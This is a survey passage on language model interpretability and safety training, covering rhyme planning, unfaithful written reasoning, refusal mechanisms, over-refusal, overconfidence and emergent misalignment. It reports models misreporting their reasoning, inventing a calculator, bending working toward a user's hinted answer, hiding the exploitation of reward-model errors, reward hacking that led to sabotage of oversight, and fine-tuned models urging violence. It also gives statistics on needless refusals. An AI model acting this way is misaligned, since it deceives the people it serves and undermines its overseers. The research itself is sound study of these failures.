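Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to write a particular later word or idea, which they call forward planning. That representation must also shape the preceding words so that they lead up to that word or idea, which they call backward planning. In their clearest test, the model needs to plan only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", it has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant".

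The researchers tested models from the Qwen-3 family. The smallest two, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always chose "a", while the one with 14 billion got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Features for the coming noun were active before the model wrote the article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely where it was correct, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had failed. Most of the effect passed through other features that promote the article. The researchers found the same kind of mechanism in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", which is evidence against the explanation that the models treat "an accountant" as one long word. Some models could calculate that one dog was left and still wrote "there are 1 dog".

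Planning over a whole line is harder to establish. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They generated first lines for ten rhyme sounds and steered each model toward a new rhyme at the last word of the first line. In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. For example, the line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

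The change of rhyme alone is weak evidence of planning. A model that improvised every word would still use the first line to choose the rhyme. If steering had made "wing" in the first line resemble "night", the improvised line would also end in a word like "light". The evidence for planning therefore depends on the words between the two rhymes.

To examine those words, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what remained, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". All the models restored the original rhyme sound more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new sound about as often as ordinary lines led to their original sound. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in these models.

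Hanna and Ameisen reached a different conclusion about couplets. When they steered the two largest Qwen-3 models in their couplet tests towards a new rhyme, the models produced it about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. With the steering still on, they then had the models choose the last word again, after either the original line or the line written under steering. The new rhyme was about as likely in both cases, so steering didn't seem to make the models choose earlier words that led up to it.

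The two tests measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide any effect of the preceding words on the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so their test is more sensitive to that effect. But a vector averaged over lines ending in "night" and "light" may encode some of those words' meaning as well as their sound. The model might then write about darkness and lamps, which would make "light" a likely ending, without having chosen the word in advance.

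Hanna and Ameisen's graphs suggest how a Qwen-3 model can rhyme with little planning. Near the end of the second line, features that represent the approaching line end direct attention back to the first line and copy its rhyme sound forward. In a minority of poems, the model with 14 billion weights also had features for a specific word before writing it, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated features like these in simple stories, the models sometimes wrote the whole phrase. This looks like planning a few words ahead rather than a whole line.

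### Encoded and used

Ma and Rui compared probing and patching on the same couplets. In the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models they tested, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. By this measure, all three families seemed to plan the rhyme at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models.

Patching gave different results. The researchers replaced the hidden states in every layer at one position with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme. The table shows how often the model then wrote the new rhyme.

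| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Replacing the representation at a single layer there redirected the rhyme up to 63% of the time, with the highest rate at layer 33. In the early layers, intervening at the rhyme word was effective, but its influence fell sharply around layer 30 as that of the line break rose. Ma and Rui traced the transfer of information from the rhyme word to the line break to five attention heads, which are attention computations that run in parallel with others in the same layer. Patching only the route through these five heads gave the new rhyme 57% of the time. The estimates are rough because they come from five pairs of couplets with 20 samples each,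 and at layer 33 the rate varied from 40% to 90% between pairs.

In the other models, the rhyme was encoded at the line break but not used there. Attention at the line break can copy the sound of the word before it, and may copy much else about the line. If later positions attend to the rhyme word itself, changing the copy has no effect, even though a probe still detects it.

The other models may still plan. A model could choose its ending at the rhyme word or halfway through the second line, or spread the choice over several positions so that no single replacement removes it. Ma and Rui patched the rhyme word, the line break and the first few words of the second line, which their prompts supplied, but not the words that the model wrote afterwards. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a strong effect in Gemma2 9B as well as Gemma3 27B. The effect was slightly weaker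 than that of steering at the rhyme word, perhaps because some information passes directly from the rhyme word to later positions.

The evidence that models plan rhymes is weaker for smaller models. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at every position in unfinished poems and found an effect concentrated at the last token of the prompt. The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of Haiku's planning site. According to a July 2026 correction, the line break has no causal effect in these two models. In the main example, the rhyme is the next word after the prompt, so controlling it from the last token shows little about planning.

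Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot couplet from the Haiku study. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last step. The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote "sorted", several tokens before the number. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket early and leave out the instruction to sort by that element, and the program failed its test.

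Whether a model prepares later words therefore depends on the task as well as the model's size. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also measured how much information hidden states share with later ones, and found that it extended further ahead in tasks that required a longer view. Ma and Rui's probes could predict nearby tokens in random passages of ordinary text, but eight tokens ahead they did no better than a guess based on how common each token is.

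Hanna and Ameisen suggest that, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path task, ordinary training gives models little reason to plan, because the training text supplies "an" even when the model fails to predict it. But Haiku's rabbit and Gemma-3-27B's line break show that training can produce some planning when planning makes later words easier to predict.

### Written reasoning and the computation behind it

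Reasoning tokens are part of the context, so they can affect the answer, but they may still misrepresent how the model reached it. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, the model instead described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition from text written by people, separately from learning to do it.

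They also compared three cases in which Haiku wrote out its working. In one, it had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it really computed the root of 64. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't do directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. This doesn't prove that no calculation took place, because the method misses much of what a model does.

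The last case added a hint to the cosine problem. The user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and gotten 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, and Haiku divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. The same change to the square root problem had no such effect, and the model still found the right answer.

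Without access to a model's weights, researchers can use behavioural tests to measure how often its explanations leave out something that influenced its answers. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that appeared to reveal the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so the rates may no longer apply. Leaving out the hint shows that the reasoning is incomplete, but it doesn't show that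 all of the reasoning is invented.

Models can also easily use such hints without writing anything down. Later in 2025, the research organisation METR made the hints harder to use, so that the models had to work through several steps. Their written reasoning then nearly always revealed the hints. This fits the limits Merrill and Sabharwal describe for a single forward pass, and suggests that written reasoning is most informative on problems a model can't solve without it.

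Internal representations can reveal an influence that a model doesn't report. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in the program that scores responses during training, and to keep this secret. One feature for these errors was active in all 100 short chats they tried, but in only one when the same messages appeared without the chat markers. The model often added an unrequested verse about its own poem, which was one of the things the scoring program supposedly favoured. Suppressing features of this kind reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

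The researchers knew what they were looking for, which made the search much easier. They warn that the method could easily miss a dangerous mechanism in another model, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that the model is safe.

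## Comparisons of models before and after safety training

Developers use the same post-training methods to teach a model to follow instructions, write helpful answers and refuse certain requests. Several companies release both a base model and its finished version, so outside researchers can compare the two.

### Learning from examples and preferences

Post-training normally starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect conversations with good replies, including refusals of harmful requests, and train the model to predict those replies token by token. The loss is the same as in base model training, but the training set is small and carefully chosen.

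Good replies take skill to write, and people often find it easier to say which of two replies is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how developers use such judgements. The model writes two replies to a prompt and a person picks one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score r that predicts people's choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

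If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. The language model then writes many more replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those it has learned from. Without a limit, training could push the language model towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting away from the old model, and training maximises the average of

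r(x, y) − β × log [new p(y|x) / old p(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is a whole reply and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

new p(y|x) = old p(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all replies add up to one.

Suppose the old model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.10, and a refusal scores two points more than any other reply. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a refusal by exp(2 / 0.5), or about 55. The odds rise from 1:9 to about 6:1, which is a probability of 0.86. The table shows how much this depends on β.

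| β | Odds of a refusal multiplied by | New probability of a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 0.997 |

The starting model matters just as much. If it refused only once in a million replies, the same reward with β at 0.5 would raise this to about once in 18,000. Supervised examples help by first making the desired replies reasonably common. Under the formula, which real training only approximates, a reply's probability never falls to zero, so some unwanted replies always remain possible.

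Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims for the same solution without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log [new p(y|x) / old p(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, which is far too long to calculate. But people's choices depend only on the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The loss for a preferred reply w and a rejected reply l is therefore

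L = −log σ(β log [new p(w|x) / old p(w|x)] − β log [new p(l|x) / old p(l|x)])

with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the loss falls to 0.41 with β at 0.5. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round give the strongest training signal. In tests on models with up to six billion weights, DPO did at least as well as the usual form of RLHF at summaries and short dialogues.

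### Training a model to reason about written rules

Examples and preferences show a model which replies are acceptable without stating the rules behind them. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, trains the model on the rules themselves. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Developers add the relevant safety policy to a prompt, tell a reasoning model to consult it, and record the reasoning and the answer. Another model, also given the policy, filters out unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it, before a further stage of reinforcement learning.

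*STAR-1* (2025) is an open version of this approach with about a thousand training examples. Its policies cover eight categories of harm and draw on the usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

OpenAI found that training a model either to comply or to refuse made the outcome depend too much on what the request seemed to reveal about the user's intent. For example, o3 fully answered one request for technical information about pyrotechnics and refused another for exactly the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore changed the reward to judge the answer instead of the request:

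reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a fully harmful answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and a refusal that offers a safe alternative scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The rewards for these invented scores are 0, 0.2 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the most useful reply the policy allows. OpenAI calls such replies safe-completions.

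Yuan and colleagues tested the change by training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They graded four replies to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The version with the new reward was safer on requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on the rest. They saw similar patterns when they compared o3 with GPT-5, but those models differ in many other ways, so the first comparison is better evidence of the reward's effect.

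A model trained to reason about rules can still give unsafe replies some of the time. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones, then drew eight replies to each harmful request. Many requests that received an unsafe reply on a single try received a safe one more than half the time. Unsafe replies also tended to have hidden states closer to those of the model before this training, which suggests some of its old behaviour survived.

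They used this to select the reply whose hidden state was least like the old model's. On three tests, this cut the rate of unsafe replies by an average of 28% to 35%. They describe the loss in performance as minimal, but in their results, scores were about 8% lower on school mathematics and 11% lower on general knowledge. The models they trained had between 0.5 billion and 14 billion weights, so the results may not apply to OpenAI's much larger models.

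### How deep safety training goes

The best-known comparison of models before and after safety training is *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). It measured how much the next-token distributions of the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B differed from those of their base models at each token of harmful answers to 330 requests. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Safety training had made the models unlikely to begin a harmful answer, but had changed their predictions much less once such an answer was under way.

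A refusal's opening words strongly influence the rest of the reply. The Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests when it generated the whole reply, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither model had been through safety training, but base models learn from ordinary text that people who begin with such words seldom go on to help.

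Refusals are also very uniform. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the Llama-2 chat model's refusals of 50 harmful requests in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*. Every refusal began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill". They proposed a defence that draws the first token of every reply from the tokens that usually open a refusal, then lets the model write the rest. A word like "I" can also begin an ordinary answer, so harmless requests still get useful replies.

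Interfering with a model's context or weights can weaken its refusals, but defences exist. In five models, one defence in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) recovered 63% to 83% of the lost probability that a response would open with a refusal.

The training loss partly explains this shallowness. As the first section explained, training pushes up the logit of the true token by 1 minus its probability. If a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.10, the push is 0.90. If it gives a later word 0.95, because the sentence is already clearly a refusal, the push is only 0.05. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove that later tokens contribute little to learning if the base model is nearly certain of them, in both supervised training and DPO.

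Their measurements support a weaker version of this argument. In two Llama base models, the average probability of the next token in a refusal rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. At that probability, the training signal is still about half its maximum, so later tokens provide a weaker but not negligible signal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that affect them receive a training signal from many terms of the loss.

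Qi and colleagues point to the training data as well. People don't naturally write a refusal that begins with half a harmful answer. A model that reliably refuses from the first word doesn't produce such replies either, so the reward model never scores them. To fill this gap, the researchers trained the Llama-2 chat model further on 256 harmful requests. In half the cases, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other behaviour.

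After this training, the model differed from the base model much further into harmful answers, and it became much better at returning to a refusal after a bad start. Its general quality barely changed. Judges preferred its replies to those of an older model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The training still used an ordinary next-token loss, so the loss alone can't explain why safety training stays shallow.

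*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to decide later, after it has written an assessment. The effect of the training spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards.

### Safety signals later in a reply

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that recovery training of this kind works less well as the harmful text gets longer. After 500 tokens of harmful text, a Gemma 2 model with recovery training returned to a refusal in 47% to 61% of replies, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% for the same model without it.

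The models nevertheless held information about the harm. Zhang and colleagues inserted the assistant header, the tokens that open the model's turn in the chat template, at various points in a reply. A simple probe trained on the hidden states at those tokens distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy across several families of models. Probes at the last ordinary token of the reply did considerably worse. The signal at the header also became clearer as a reply grew longer, presumably because there was more of the answer to judge.

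The researchers also tested whether inserting the header changed the output. They periodically copied the unfinished reply, added the header to the copy and let the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the model began to refuse, the software stopped the original reply. For most of the well-trained models, this caught more than 95% of harmful replies at every length they tried. One likely reason is that safety training mostly teaches models to refuse immediately after the header, and inserting it again recreates those conditions.

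Reasoning models generate their working before the answer, which adds another early decision. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three reasoning models that DeepSeek made from Llama and Qwen models with ordinary chat models from the same families. Within each pair, the refusal signals were fairly similar while the models processed harmful requests. At the first generated token, the reasoning model's signal fell relative to the chat model's, by 20% to 189% on the researchers' scale.

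The reasoning usually began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refused. Replacing this first token with "Safety" cut unsafe replies from 37% to 4% in the Llama-based model with eight billion weights and from 49% to 20% in a Qwen-based model with seven billion. Longer safety phrases were no more reliable. Training a single artificial token for this position, while leaving the model's own weights unchanged, reduced the rates to 2% and 5%. A token trained in the same way for the start of the user's prompt raised the rates above their original levels, to 42% and 65%, so the benefit depended on the token's position.

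In these models, the first token in the reply is also the first one generated, but diffusion language models can fill in the end of a reply before the beginning. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, found that two such models, LLaDA and Dream, usually settled on words like "sorry" in the first 8% of generation steps and near the start of the text. To test whether time or position mattered more, they fixed the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't help you" at different positions in the reply before generation began. The table gives the share of unsafe replies from the base models.

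| Position of the refusal | LLaDA base | Dream base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No refusal added | 86% | 66% |
| At the start | 8% | 11% |
| One eighth of the way through | 17% | 25% |
| Halfway through | 35% | 49% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 42% | 60% |

Settling on a refusal sentence early in generation made the base diffusion models safer wherever the sentence appeared in the reply, because these models use the text on both sides of a gap. The effect was much stronger when the sentence came at the start.

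The models often predicted a refusal at first but then gave an unsafe reply. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies after post-training, a refusal appeared among its predictions, but the software kept it in only 4%. In safe replies, it kept the refusal 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues wrote a decoding rule that fixes a refusal word in place if it persists through the early steps. This lowered the rate of unsafe replies without further training.

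### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

To refuse only harmful requests, a model has to distinguish them from harmless ones. Researchers look for this distinction by taking the average hidden state on harmful requests and subtracting the average on harmless ones. The resulting direction often controls refusal. When researchers add it to the hidden states during a harmless request, a chat model typically refuses.

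*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) looked for the refusal directions of several chat models in the corresponding base models. The base models' hidden states also pointed along these directions when a request was harmful and away from them when it was harmless. The paper concludes that safety training repurposes a representation the base model already has.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They calculated a refusal direction from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and found it very different from the finished model's. The finished model refused all of 100 harmless requests when they added its own direction, but only 8% when they added the base model's.

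The two results are compatible because the experiments test different things. A base model can distinguish harmful requests along the direction that the chat model later uses. But a direction calculated from the base model also captures other differences, which may not be linked to refusal in the finished model. There was also less refusal behaviour to measure in the base model, which refused only 21% of harmful requests, compared with 98% for the finished model.

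Post-training changed the model's representation of facts much less. Du and colleagues patched hidden states between true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", to find where the model stored this knowledge. The locations in the base and finished versions were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.98. A probe trained to recognise true statements in the base model was nearly as accurate on the finished model as a probe trained on the finished model, with a difference of no more than four percentage points.

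Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows in more detail how the parts of a refusal connect. The model refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia because mixing them releases a toxic gas. It would advertise either product alone, so it had to recognise the danger of the combination.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular dangers, most of which were active in ordinary text as well as chats. These fed into more general features for harmful requests, which were typically active when a user asked for something inappropriate, and which led the model to refuse. Transcoders trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that the model learns about many kinds of harm in its original training, and that fine-tuning connects them to a shared response. This fits the evidence from base models, but they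 had no record of the connections forming.

Across 200 harmful prompts, several dozen loosely grouped features consistently contributed to refusals. A single direction may therefore be a useful summary of a more complicated mechanism. Recognising harm and refusing are also distinct steps, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *HARC* (2026) calculated separate directions for harmfulness and refusal and found that they diverged in some layers, most strongly in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The general structure appeared in five model families.

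Findings like these have led some researchers to argue that post-training mainly changes a model's surface behaviour. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) considers the evidence compatible with this idea for some models, but insufficient to show that post-training changes only style or that safety is just an added filter. Refusal may also begin before post-training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections on safety to a base model's pretraining text. On one test, the rate of unsafe replies fell from 9.9% to between 1.0% and 2.9% before any fine-tuning.

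### Refusing harmless requests

Training that strengthens a model's refusals can also make it refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Beyond Safe Data* gives two examples from SafeLM, an earlier model whose developers had also built safety into its original training. SafeLM refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, calling the style inappropriate, and declined to design an advertisement for nappies because they are a children's product.

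Yang and colleagues measured this cost for several safety methods. The table compares the original models with versions that use the trained first token or the *STAR-1* examples. The last column gives failures on XSTest, a set of prompts designed mainly to detect needless refusals.

| Model | Version | Unsafe replies | XSTest failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1, Llama, 8B | Original | 37.3% | 5.2% |
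| | Trained first token | 2.2% | 11.6% |
| | STAR-1 | 0.3% | 25.2% |
| R1, Qwen, 7B | Original | 49.2% | 13.2% |
| | Trained first token | 4.8% | 37.2% |
| | STAR-1 | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 5.8% | 1.6% |
| | Trained first token | 0.0% | 11.2% |
| | STAR-1 | 0.0% | 44.8% |

For the Llama-based model, the trained token removed nearly all unsafe replies on this test, with a moderate rise in XSTest failures. STAR-1 removed most of the remaining unsafe replies but had more than twice as many XSTest failures as the trained token. Qwen3-8B had little room to improve on unsafe replies, and with STAR-1 it failed almost half of XSTest. A developer who measured only unsafe replies would see no difference between STAR-1 and the trained token for this model.

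The order of training can also matter. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes an experiment in which models learned both to refuse harmful requests and to admit when they didn't know an answer. When the safety training came first, the models refused harmful requests reliably but lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers. In the reverse order, they learned both kinds of refusal without a large loss. Over-refusal is therefore not a fixed consequence of making models safe, and OpenAI tried to reduce it with safe-completions, which rewarded helpful answers within the rules.

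Training can also affect behaviour that developers didn't mean to change. Post-training as a whole commonly makes a model's answers less varied and its estimates of certainty less accurate. The next section describes the unintended effects of narrow training on a single trait.

### Less variety

Under the reward formula, a small preference can remove a lot of variety. Suppose a model uses each of two story openings half the time, and people prefer the first in 55% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.2. With β at 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the first opening by exp(4), so the model then uses it 98% of the time.

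Supervised examples can have a similar effect, because they cover a narrower range of text than the original training data. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Larger models produced a wider range of meanings than smaller ones before post-training, but a narrower range afterwards. Variety also fell as the number of training examples grew and as the models fitted them more closely.

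*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) used Olmo 3, an open model family with published versions from every stage of post-training, to find where the loss of variety occurs. It tested 13 models on 15 tasks. The same training method reduced variety by different amounts depending on the data that came before it, so the method alone can't be responsible. The paper also concluded that the loss is in the weights and isn't caused by writing out reasoning before an answer. Comparing stages is more informative than comparing only a base model with its finished version, but each stage still changes both the data and the starting weights.

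### Overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%. A common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Zero is perfect. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured it before and after post-training on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test.

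| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy changed little, but the post-trained models became far too confident. Gemma-3-27B was right 48% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.48. If it was overconfident throughout, it gave its answers an average probability of about 96%.

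The size of the change depends on the models and on how researchers measure confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions and found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7% and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1%. Using the chat template raised ECE by another 2.7%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-trained models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from the user. RLHF can also encourage a model to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. A later section covers a public update in which this tendency became conspicuous.

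The reward formula suggests why training can improve accuracy while making calibration worse. Suppose that on a certain kind of question, a base model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and these are also the chances that each answer is correct. If a correct answer earns one point, the first answer earns 0.2 points more on average. With β at 0.05, training raises the probability of the first answer from 60% to about 99%. Sampled answers are then right about 60% of the time instead of 52%, but the model's confidence is almost 40 points too high. Rewarding only correct answers therefore encourages a model to always give its best guess. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that ordinary grading encourages guessing.

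Base models can also be well calibrated when their confidence is measured over the meaning of an answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found this even in models with a billion weights or fewer, provided they answered directly. Post-training could break this calibration, and so could step-by-step reasoning, which made base models underconfident on mathematics problems. Comparing a base model that answers directly with a post-trained model that reasons first would therefore mix the effects of post-training and reasoning.

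Nobody has fully explained what changes inside the network. Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which adjust a model's confidence much as the temperature setting does, without changing the order of the most likely tokens. These neurons were nearly the same before and after post-training, so they don't account for the difference.

Post-training doesn't have to harm calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that has a model write several solutions and ranks them by the model's confidence in each final answer. Training on these rankings improved calibration on mathematics and multiple-choice tests without lowering accuracy.

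## Experiments in which narrow training changes general behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its answers to unrelated questions. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. They then asked the model about other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, or called for wiping out humanity.

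Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment. To measure it, they had another model rate each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20% of replies to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of replies to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code didn't produce it.

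The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the request, so that the user asked for it for a security course. The broad misalignment then largely disappeared. The code was nearly identical in both versions, so it can't cause the misalignment on its own. The versions differed in what the reply implied about the writer's intentions.

This control may not work in every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found that 1.8% to 5.2% of replies were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The expected difference appeared only in the first training step, which pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more when the code had no educational purpose.

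### Bad advice and rewarded errors

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed that it isn't limited to code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong answers in any of these fields produced misalignment, and correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the cause can't simply be a loss of safety training.

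Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and it became misaligned too. Because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, they suspect that training drew on something the model already represented. The model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning.

Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code examples were bad. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to almost remove it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similarly quick recovery but traced much of it to a difference in length between the good and bad replies. Once the lengths matched, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

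A more realistic danger is a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on coding problems, it showed no broad misalignment on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. In 2025, Anthropic reported emergent misalignment from such cheating in its production training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute, found some of the effect outside a company's own training, as its title indicates.

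### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This tool resembles the transcoders described earlier, but it reconstructs a hidden state from a few active features instead of imitating a feed-forward network. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activity had risen strongly after training on wrong answers. They steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

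The strongest of the ten features, the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a role. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features represented sarcasm.

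The toxic persona feature's activity separated all the misaligned models in the main experiments from the aligned ones. It also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the ordinary test found no misalignment. This makes it a promising warning sign, although the researchers had selected it using a test for the behaviour it was meant to predict.

Open models give similar results. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four such models with single features and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

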